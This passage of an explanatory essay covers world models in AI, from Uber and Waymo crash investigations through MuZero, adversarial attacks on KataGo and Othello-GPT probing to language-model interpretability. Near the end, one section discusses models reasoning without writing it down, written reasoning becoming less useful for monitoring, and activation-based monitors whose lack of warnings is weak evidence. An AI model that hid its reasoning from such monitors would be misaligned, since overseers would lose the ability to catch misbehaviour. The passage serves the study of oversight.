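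Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The company told the NTSB that the new version classified Herzberg correctly from about 88 meters away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This version included other changes, so the result does not show how much the retained history contributed. The engineers had also studied this crash more closely than any other case, so the test provides little evidence about other gaps in the model.

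In principle, someone could have found this gap before the crash by asking how the rules would treat a person crossing in the middle of a block. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks from its system's limitations, which suggests that the company had no reliable way to make sure someone checked for such gaps.

### Learned and explicit parts in current systems

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, now gives far more of the work to learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with these main steps:

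1. A network combines camera, lidar and radar data. It outputs a readable list of objects along with embeddings, lists of numbers that carry further detail without labels.
2. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it can prompt the car to turn around even though the lane is clear.
3. A third network uses both sets of outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.
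4. A separate validation layer checks the proposed path.

In Uber's software, an object's predicted path depended heavily on its label. Waymo's predictor also receives the embeddings, which should help with objects that fit no category well. Waymo still keeps the readable objects and road layout, and uses them to check the car's plans as it drives. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the validation layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. But the company describes this layer as AI-based too, so it is more than a list of hand-written rules that an engineer could read.

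Waymo's simulator similarly keeps a compact, structured description of the scene and uses learned models to generate the matching camera and lidar data. Evidence that such simulations are realistic comes mostly from the companies that make them. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reported that Waymo relies on internal benchmarks, while a competitor, Waabi, gives its own simulator a realism score of 99.7 percent.

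A pure end-to-end system turns camera images directly into driving commands, without producing a readable list of objects in between. Tesla moved toward this design with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which its 2024 release notes described as a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president warned that relying on such systems is risky because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo competes with the companies that build them, but it is reasonable to worry that errors are harder to diagnose without a readable list of objects.

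### School buses and other recent failures

*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that over more than 170 million miles through December 2025, Waymo's cars had 82 to 92 percent fewer crashes, depending on the type of crash, than an average human driver would have had over the same distance. These are company figures, and despite the good average, the cars made a cluster of errors around school buses.

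In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on while the stop arms were still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the behavior to an August software release. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus. In Waymo's published design, a learned model makes such predictions, but the recall report does not describe the change in detail. In November, Waymo updated the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

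This diagnosis is nearly as specific as the one in Tempe, but the problem continued. In Austin on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) recounts that the worker wrongly answered no and the car drove past. By November, NHTSA was investigating whether the update had failed, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations had happened after the update. Waymo may have been right about the first cause but missed others.

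Waymo gave a less precise explanation for why its cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognize the zone. The car's model of the road could be correct if only the priorities were wrong, but not if the car failed to recognize the zone. Waymo updated the software in June to address both problems, but after further incidents California barred its cars from freeways in November. Waymo then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy.

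Investigators have established less about Tesla's system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviewed nine crashes and raised concerns that the software did not detect when glare or airborne dust had degraded its cameras, or warned drivers too late. In other crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. These findings describe what the system missed but, unlike the Tempe investigation, do not identify an internal step that failed.

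The difference probably comes partly from the available evidence. Uber gave investigators a comprehensive record of one trip, while limitations in Tesla's data and labeling prevented a uniform analysis of its crashes. The fatal Tesla crash cannot count against end-to-end driving, because it happened in November 2023, before the general release of version 12. NHTSA moved its investigation of the Tesla crashes to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026.

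## Chess and Go programs, and the bitter lesson

After a self-driving car crashes, it can be hard to tell whether its model of the road or its judgment was at fault, because nobody can write down exactly how traffic behaves. Chess and Go have exact rules that fit on a few pages, so a program that contains them can predict the result of any move perfectly, though it still has to judge which positions are good. Over about two decades, researchers built programs that learned to judge positions through training, and then programs that also learned most of what the rules had provided.

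### From hand-tuned to learned judgment

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used explicit knowledge both to generate moves and to evaluate positions. It generated its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those and so on, at more than 100 million positions per second. It could rarely search to the end of a game, so it stopped at some depth and scored the positions there with an evaluation function, which added up points for thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. People had set most of the point values by hand. Deep Blue then worked backward from the scores to choose a move. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions worth +2 and −3 to Deep Blue, while move B leads to +1 or 0. A good opponent will pick the lower score, so A is worth −3, B is worth 0, and Deep Blue plays B.

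This approach did not work for Go. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn. Hand-written evaluation failed because concepts such as territory and influence depend on the whole board. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned its evaluation from 30 million positions in expert human games and from playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi.

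AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates who will win. The search uses the policy to decide which moves to examine and the value to score the positions where it stops. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. The network learns to predict the winner of each game and to imitate the moves that the search chose. Since the search usually chooses better moves than the policy alone, imitating it improves the policy, which in turn improves later searches.

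### MuZero: learning the game as well

AlphaZero's search still relied on a perfect simulator of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, has three learned functions:

- Representation, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a set of numbers, the hidden state s⁰.
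- Dynamics, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns an immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- Prediction, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

Here k counts imagined moves. To choose a real move in a board game, MuZero computes s⁰ from the board and then runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a path of imagined moves from s⁰. At every hidden state s along the way, it takes the action a with the highest value of

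Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, and P(s, a) is the probability the policy gives it. N(s) is the number of earlier choices made from s, N(s, a) is the number of those that were a, and c is about 1.3 in a search of this size. The second term steers the search toward moves that the policy rates as probable but few simulations have tried. When a simulation takes an action for the first time, g produces a new hidden state, and f gives its policy and value. The program then updates the averages for every move on the path with this value. After the last simulation, it favors the move that the most simulations chose.

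To train the three functions, the researchers took positions from MuZero's own games and ran the model forward five steps, using the moves that had followed. They adjusted the weights to reduce the errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies. Nothing in training compared the hidden state with the board, so the hidden state can leave out Go stones that no longer affect the score or any sensible move. Shuffling the numbers in the hidden state and adjusting g and f to match would also leave every prediction the same, so there is no reason for any particular number to stand for a particular square.

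*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a version of MuZero that also had to reconstruct its observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the program behaved much as before. Because people can't read or correct MuZero's model, it is not an explicit world model in the stricter sense.

Although Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules, the real rules still entered in a few places:

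| Where a program needs the rules | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the position after an imagined move | Exact simulator | Learned dynamics function |
| Legal moves in the actual position | Exact list | Exact list |
| Legal moves in imagined positions | Exact list | Learned policy, with no filter |
| End of an imagined game | Simulator stops the search and gives the result | Learned value; the search can continue past the end |
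| Moves and results in training games | Real game | Real game |

The researchers also used their knowledge of chess to choose the input. They gave the network the last 100 board states, compared with eight in Go, so it could predict draws correctly.

Both programs choose from an exact list of the legal moves in the actual position, so neither can play an illegal move, however badly its network performs. This guarantee holds in every position, but it covers only legality. MuZero might still choose a legal move because its search included a continuation that the rules forbid. To avoid this, Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on the network learning not to suggest moves that never occur in training games.

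MuZero seems to have lost little strength by learning its model instead of being given the rules. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, searching with the learned model worked about as well as searching with a perfect one, even when searches lasted ten seconds instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari video games, performance stopped improving after about 100 simulations per move, possibly because the model was less accurate there.

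*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports a more general limit. MuZero's model can become less accurate the more a way of playing differs from those that produced its training data. In one test, the researchers replaced the learned policy that guides the search with equal probabilities for all actions. In almost every environment, this hurt planning with MuZero's model more than planning with the true model. The learned policy had helped by keeping the search near situations covered by the training data. An exact simulator doesn't need this protection because its rules also hold in positions nobody has seen.

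### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), drew a general conclusion from such programs in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He starts by observing that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project.

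Citing chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off. Building it in takes time away from work on general methods, and it tends to complicate programs in ways that make it harder to use more computation. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving with scale. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods that can discover things like space, objects or symmetries, rather than simple ideas about them. Marcus and Lenat recommended nearly the opposite.

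Chess supports this account, though less neatly than Sutton's summary suggests. Deep Blue won through massive search, but it also had thousands of hand-made features, so its victory shows that search with a good deal of knowledge beat approaches that relied on knowledge and searched less. The later development of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, fits the argument better. Stockfish added a small neural network for evaluation in 2020 and had dropped its hand-written evaluation entirely by 2024.

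KataGo, a Go program from 2019, is harder to reconcile with Sutton's argument. It learns by self-play, but its developer, David Wu, added hand-made inputs, such as a marker for stones that the opponent can capture in a forced sequence. He also added extra training targets, such as which player will own each point. Together with changes to the network and the training process, these additions made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier open programs. KataGo still improved with more computation, and it became the strongest publicly available Go program. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to.

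The rules of a game are a different kind of knowledge from advice about good play. Stockfish and KataGo still search with exact rules, and there is no sign that this has held them back. MuZero replaces the rules inside its search with a learned model, but it learned from an enormous number of games in which the real rules carried out every move and decided the winner. A robot or a car can't practice this way unless someone first builds a realistic enough simulator. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to Sutton's examples for the lesson to apply. Games are unusually favorable because practice is easy and the result is always clear.

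Sutton's examples all concern better performance, either winning more games or labeling speech and images more accurately. They offer no evidence about guarantees of a program's behavior. Proving that a chess program never makes an illegal move requires a correct statement of the rules, however much computation is available.

### Replies to the bitter lesson

Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson* that general methods still need human work, but in different places. People design the network, choose the training procedure and label the examples. They also built convolution into image-recognition networks, which would otherwise need far more computation to train. Brooks also thought some failures came from building in too little. One network read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red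 and can recognize red in different lighting. He added that progress in chips was slowing and that Sutton had left out the cost of data, energy and human design.

Sutton had already granted that modern vision systems use convolution and certain other invariances, so he and Brooks disagree mainly about how much more to build in. Large systems have kept growing since 2019 despite the costs Brooks raised. His point about the stop sign is more relevant to reliability, since a network can recognize most signs correctly and still lack a simple piece of knowledge that would prevent a dangerous error.

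A commenter on Brooks's essay suggested testing whether built-in knowledge rules out wrong answers without ruling out right ones. The rules of chess pass this test. Uber's rule about pedestrians and crosswalks failed it because people also cross elsewhere. Hand-tuned evaluation sometimes fails it too, because a fixed bonus for a safe king can make the best move look bad.

Sutton doubts that language models follow the lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from the text they imitate. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. He also denied that imitating what people say gives them a model of the world. Developers now train language models by trial and error on mathematics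 and programming as well as on text, so the contrast with learning from experience is less sharp than it was.

Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress rather than added computation. Most Claude models released in 2026, Kaplan wrote, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that more efficient training could produce greater ability with the same computation or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

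This is evidence against the popular version of the bitter lesson, in which progress comes simply from bigger computers. It fits Sutton's essay fairly well, because he recommends general methods that make good use of computation, and a better training algorithm can be such a method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The figures would count against Sutton's view if the new algorithms worked by building in knowledge of particular subjects, but a gain in efficiency doesn't show whether they do.

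### How a weak program beat KataGo

KataGo plays far better than any human on average. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested its worst case by training another program solely to beat it. The attacking program started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full KataGo and learned slowly, so the researchers first trained it against early versions from KataGo's training. As it won more often, they moved it to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more.

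A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited this by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games after training with 0.13 percent of KataGo's computation. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

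They repeated the training against the protected KataGo, and the new attacker found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker let KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. Most amateurs would see the danger, and the attacker loses to amateurs.

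This attacker, trained with 14 percent as much computation as KataGo, also beat the version without the passing rule. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

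KataGo's search used the correct rules. Suppose the attacker can capture the ring in 20 moves, but a line of search stops after 12. The ring is still on the board at that point, so the network scores the position as a near-certain win for KataGo. Averaging thousands of such scores doesn't correct the error. A longer search sometimes reaches the capture, where the network correctly scores the position as a loss, which would explain why more search helps without solving the problem. An exact model of how the board changes cannot make up for wrong scores at the positions where the search stops.

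People could exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that a professional would almost never lose with. Other people have since used the method against several more leading Go programs.

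### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08 percent, started from hand-picked positions with rings of stones. A May 2023 version beat the original attacker in all 50 games of one test. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of games against that version at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a kind of network without convolution, because they suspected that convolution might lead a network to judge groups by local patterns and miss the shape of a large ring.

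| Defense | Win rate of a newly trained attacker | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Hand-picked ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer instead of convolution | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses did make attacks harder. A separate attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. But each defense mainly protected the program against attacks it had already faced. To a person, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to counter.

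One attack that did not involve rings led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones and then try to recapture, which a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule made illegal, but the network had not learned what followed from the rule. The attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 simulations per move.

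Because changing the network did not remove the ring weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face a strategy that exposes a shared mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), which tests whether standard self-play recovers perfect play, cites a related argument by Zhou and Riis, who expect self-play programs to become champions but not true experts, especially in games where the best move depends on a pattern across the whole position.

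Nim is the standard example of a game where a one-line rule gives the correct result for every position, but a network that has learned what usually wins can be wrong. Players take turns removing objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move loses against perfect play exactly when every column has an even number of 1s. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) are lost for that player, but changing the 6 to a 7 makes the position a win, and the network can miss that one-object difference.

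Nobody has a rule this short for judging Go positions, so the ring weakness is much harder to correct than the passing error. Wang and colleagues changed a single stone to break a ring and found that a few parts of one layer in KataGo's network responded very differently. This helps locate the faulty judgment, but it didn't give them an entry they could edit.

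## Othello-GPT: a board found inside a network

Nobody can read the numbers inside KataGo or MuZero directly, but such numbers may still contain a model of a game, and researchers have ways to check. The best-known check used Othello, and it produced the one possible exception to Marcus's claim that language models never form world models.

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the center. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then change color. One move can therefore change squares far from the new disc, and a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

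In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. Each of the 60 playable squares was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn even which squares are neighbors. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has eight layers, and each produces 512 activations for every move in the list, drawing on the activations for earlier moves.

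One version of Othello-GPT learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 percent, so memorized move lists can't explain the result.

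### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact about the world from a network's activations. Li and colleagues gave their probes the 512 activations for the latest move and trained them to classify a square as black, white or empty. The researchers got the correct labels by replaying each game with the real rules. Othello-GPT's own weights stayed fixed while the probes trained.

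They tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the activations and picks the answer with the highest total. A two-layer probe can also combine activations in more complicated ways. After the seventh layer, the probes misread this share of squares:

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Trained on human tournament games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
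| Trained on random legal games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

An error of 1.7 percent is about one wrong square per board, while 26.2 percent is about 17. The probes did better than guessing even on the untrained network, because random weights still preserve information about which squares players have used. That information is enough to tell an occupied square from an empty one, but the colors of the discs depend on all the flips.

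The version trained on tournament games had a less accurate board. It had far fewer games to learn from, about 140,000 including those set aside for testing. Predicting strong moves may also not require tracking every square, just as MuZero can ignore stones that no longer matter.

An accurate probe shows only that information about the board is present in the network's activations. The move list determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board on its own from any activations that preserve the list. This is unlikely here, because the same kind of probe did poorly on the untrained network. But the network might still hold the board information without using it. One way to test this is to alter that information inside the network and see whether the predicted moves change.

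### Editing the board

An activation intervention makes a similar swap inside a network. Suppose it is Black's turn, B4 is empty, C4 is white and D4 is black. Black can play B4, which traps C4. If researchers change the internal board so that C4 is black, the network should stop predicting B4, unless that move also traps discs along another line.

Li and colleagues made such edits in four steps:

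1. They ran the network on a partial game up to the fourth layer.
2. They adjusted the activations x for the latest move until the probe read the altered board. Each adjustment was x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step.
3. They ran the next layer and edited again, continuing to the last layer. The repeats were necessary because each layer also draws on unedited activations from earlier moves, which partly undo the change.
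4. They compared the predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If it had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

In 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 that legal play cannot reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The predictions followed the edited board, which is strong evidence that the network uses this representation to choose moves. The result may not carry over to other games, since a later study of chess-playing language models found that edits to the probed board mostly did not have the expected effect.

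Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the moves, and then the legal moves from the board. Its success on impossible boards is encouraging, but the edits tested only the second step, because the researchers supplied the altered square. In an unusual game, the network could still arrive at the wrong board and then choose moves that would be legal on it.

The low error rate is also only an average. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.01 percent would produce an illegal prediction in about one in 170 games of 60 moves. AlphaZero's exact list of legal moves rules out such errors.

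### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes did poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that the probes did poorly because of how the discs were labelled. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so representing whether a disc belongs to the player about to move is more useful than representing whether it is black.

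For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's color is then m × t, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. If the activations carry m, a weighted sum can recover it, but no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. A two-layer probe could read the colors because it can compute that product.

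Linear probes had an error below 10 percent with the labels "mine," "yours" and "empty." Editing also became simpler, because adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations can change a disc from "mine" to "yours." Baldwin (2024) reported nearly perfect results with such edits in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*.

A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers guessed the wrong categories. Marcus argues that no one can point to where a language model stores its knowledge of a person. That possibility weakens his argument as evidence that the model has no such record.

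### One procedure or many local rules

A programmer would update an Othello board with a single procedure that works for every square. Starting from the new disc, it would check each of the eight directions, pass over the opponent's discs, and flip them if the line ended at one of the player's own.

In 2024, researchers in a training program with Nanda tried to work out how Othello-GPT does this and found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. In one case study, a single unit seemed to apply roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. The unit did not apply the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is also approximate, because nothing on this line flips if D4 is empty and the move to A4 traps discs in another direction. Other rules then have to outweigh this one.

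The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a compact general procedure, but their best guess was that it doesn't. A later analysis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, explains roughly how the network copies a square's color from earlier moves. It also proposes a specific theory of how the network computes flips, then disproves it. The disproof is mild evidence that single units don't apply readable rules, though the analysis tested only one set of rules.

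Local rules would explain why removing a quarter of the openings did so little harm, because games with a new opening still contain many familiar small patterns. The network could still fail on a board with a pattern that was rare in training, even if the rest of the position were ordinary. Success in one corner would also be little evidence of success in another, a weakness shared by Marcus's digit-copying network. It would be much better evidence if the network used one shared procedure for the whole board.

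### Repeating the experiment

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After more than 20 million random games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. After only 20,000 games, the rate was 24 to 38 percent for models not previously trained on text. Earlier training on text often made the models worse at Othello.

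When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate after full training rose to between 3 and 6 percent. A program that tracked the board reliably would be about as accurate on the second move as on the first, since it only has to update the board once more. The higher error rate suggests that whatever these models learned was less reliable than it appeared in the one-move test.

Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' internals by searching for a transformation that would align one model's activations with another's. The similarity after alignment was between 69 and 97 percent, which they regard as stronger evidence for a learned board than the original probes. But two networks could have similar activations because they learned the same shortcuts. Alignment can also produce high scores by itself. In a different setup, Chawla, Hall and Lovato's *MetaOthello* (2026) found that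 even randomized probe directions reached about 68 percent after the best rotation.

Yuan and Søgaard's work makes it less likely that the original finding was a quirk of one small network. It gives little information about unusual boards, because the test games came from the same sources as the training games.

Chawla and colleagues trained single networks on both ordinary Othello and a variant, such as one that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Edits based on a probe for one game worked nearly as well in the other, so the network seems to use much the same board format for both. In another test, they scrambled the names of the squares in one game, and a single rotation of the activations was enough to translate between the games.

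Some openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the middle layers that determines which rules the network applies, and they could switch the network from one game to the other by changing it. A network could therefore also fail by updating a good representation of the board with the wrong game's rules, especially early on, when the moves fit both games. The networks had trained on both games, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a rule that wasn't in their training.

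### Places, dates and people in language models

Language models train on text about nearly everything, and researchers have no simulator that can supply the correct state of the world after each sentence. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark therefore began with facts that can be expressed as numbers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), they ran the names of places, historical figures and creative works through the Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates. The probe on the largest model explained about 90 percent of the variation in location for places around the world, but it did much worse for places within New York City. In a smaller model, changing one unit shifted the decade to which the model assigned famous songs, films and books.

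Marcus objected that such correlations do not amount to a world model. Texts tend to mention neighboring cities together, and in 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan had already estimated the locations of US cities from word statistics in newspapers. The objection is fair for the place probes, which show only that the information is present. The experiment that edited a unit is better evidence, though it concerns only dates.

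Later work relies more on interventions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity that represented Texas, although that word wasn't in the prompt. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The model was evidently using an intermediate fact about the world, but one such chain is far from a complete world model.

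The same paper examined how the model distinguishes familiar people from unfamiliar ones. Activity that leads the model to decline to answer is on by default, and a familiar name suppresses it. When the researchers forced this suppression for an invented name, the model generated a fictitious career for the person. Some false statements may therefore come from a mistaken familiarity signal, even when the model has no false information stored about the person.

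*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, comes closer to Marcus's question about records. They gave nine language models lists such as "Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam" and asked who loves pie. The models relied partly on the answer's position in the list. In longer lists, position became unreliable for items in the middle, and the models supplemented it with two other mechanisms, one of which uses the word "pie" to find "Ann." Language models therefore do keep track of particular facts, contrary to the strong form of Marcus's claim, but their method is less uniform than a database lookup.

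### How far people can read learned models

Researchers had to choose the categories for the Othello probes in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that avoids this. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the text has to carry much of the activation's information. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

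This training doesn't require the text to be true. If a passage mentions a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who never appears in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true when it recurred across neighboring words.

They also tested the descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it." Before the second line began, the description suggested that the model planned to end it with "rabbit." They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme in about half of the attempts, a much weaker effect than editing Othello-GPT's board had.

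The method has already helped engineers find the cause of an error. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Engineers can correct such examples, but predicting which other answers will change is much harder than it is after deleting a link from a street graph.

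Deleting knowledge from a model is also difficult. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to forget dangerous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap also used individual units to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

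Researchers disagree about how much of a large network people will eventually understand. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most individual units in models with up to trillions of weights are now understandable, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable design problems and weak tools. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding each unit may not be enough to predict what the network will do. In Othello-GPT, a person can read the rule about A4 and still not know which of many overlapping rules will prevail on an unfamiliar board.

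Two leading teams have scaled back their goal of fully explaining how networks work. In December 2025, Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activations into text was proving more practical.

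The need for such tools is growing because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Anthropic now uses monitors based on these translation tools in its deployed systems, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Engineers can investigate when such a monitor raises a warning, but the absence of a warning is still weak evidence that a model is behaving as intended.

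## Chess played by language models, and game rules written by them

Unlike Othello-GPT, which trained on a single game, general chatbots train on much of the internet, including the rules of chess and a huge number of recorded games. Marcus argued in 2025 that they still had no dependable model of the board. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly said no and explained that only knights can jump over other pieces. But in a game that a reader had sent in, ChatGPT jumped its queen over a knight.

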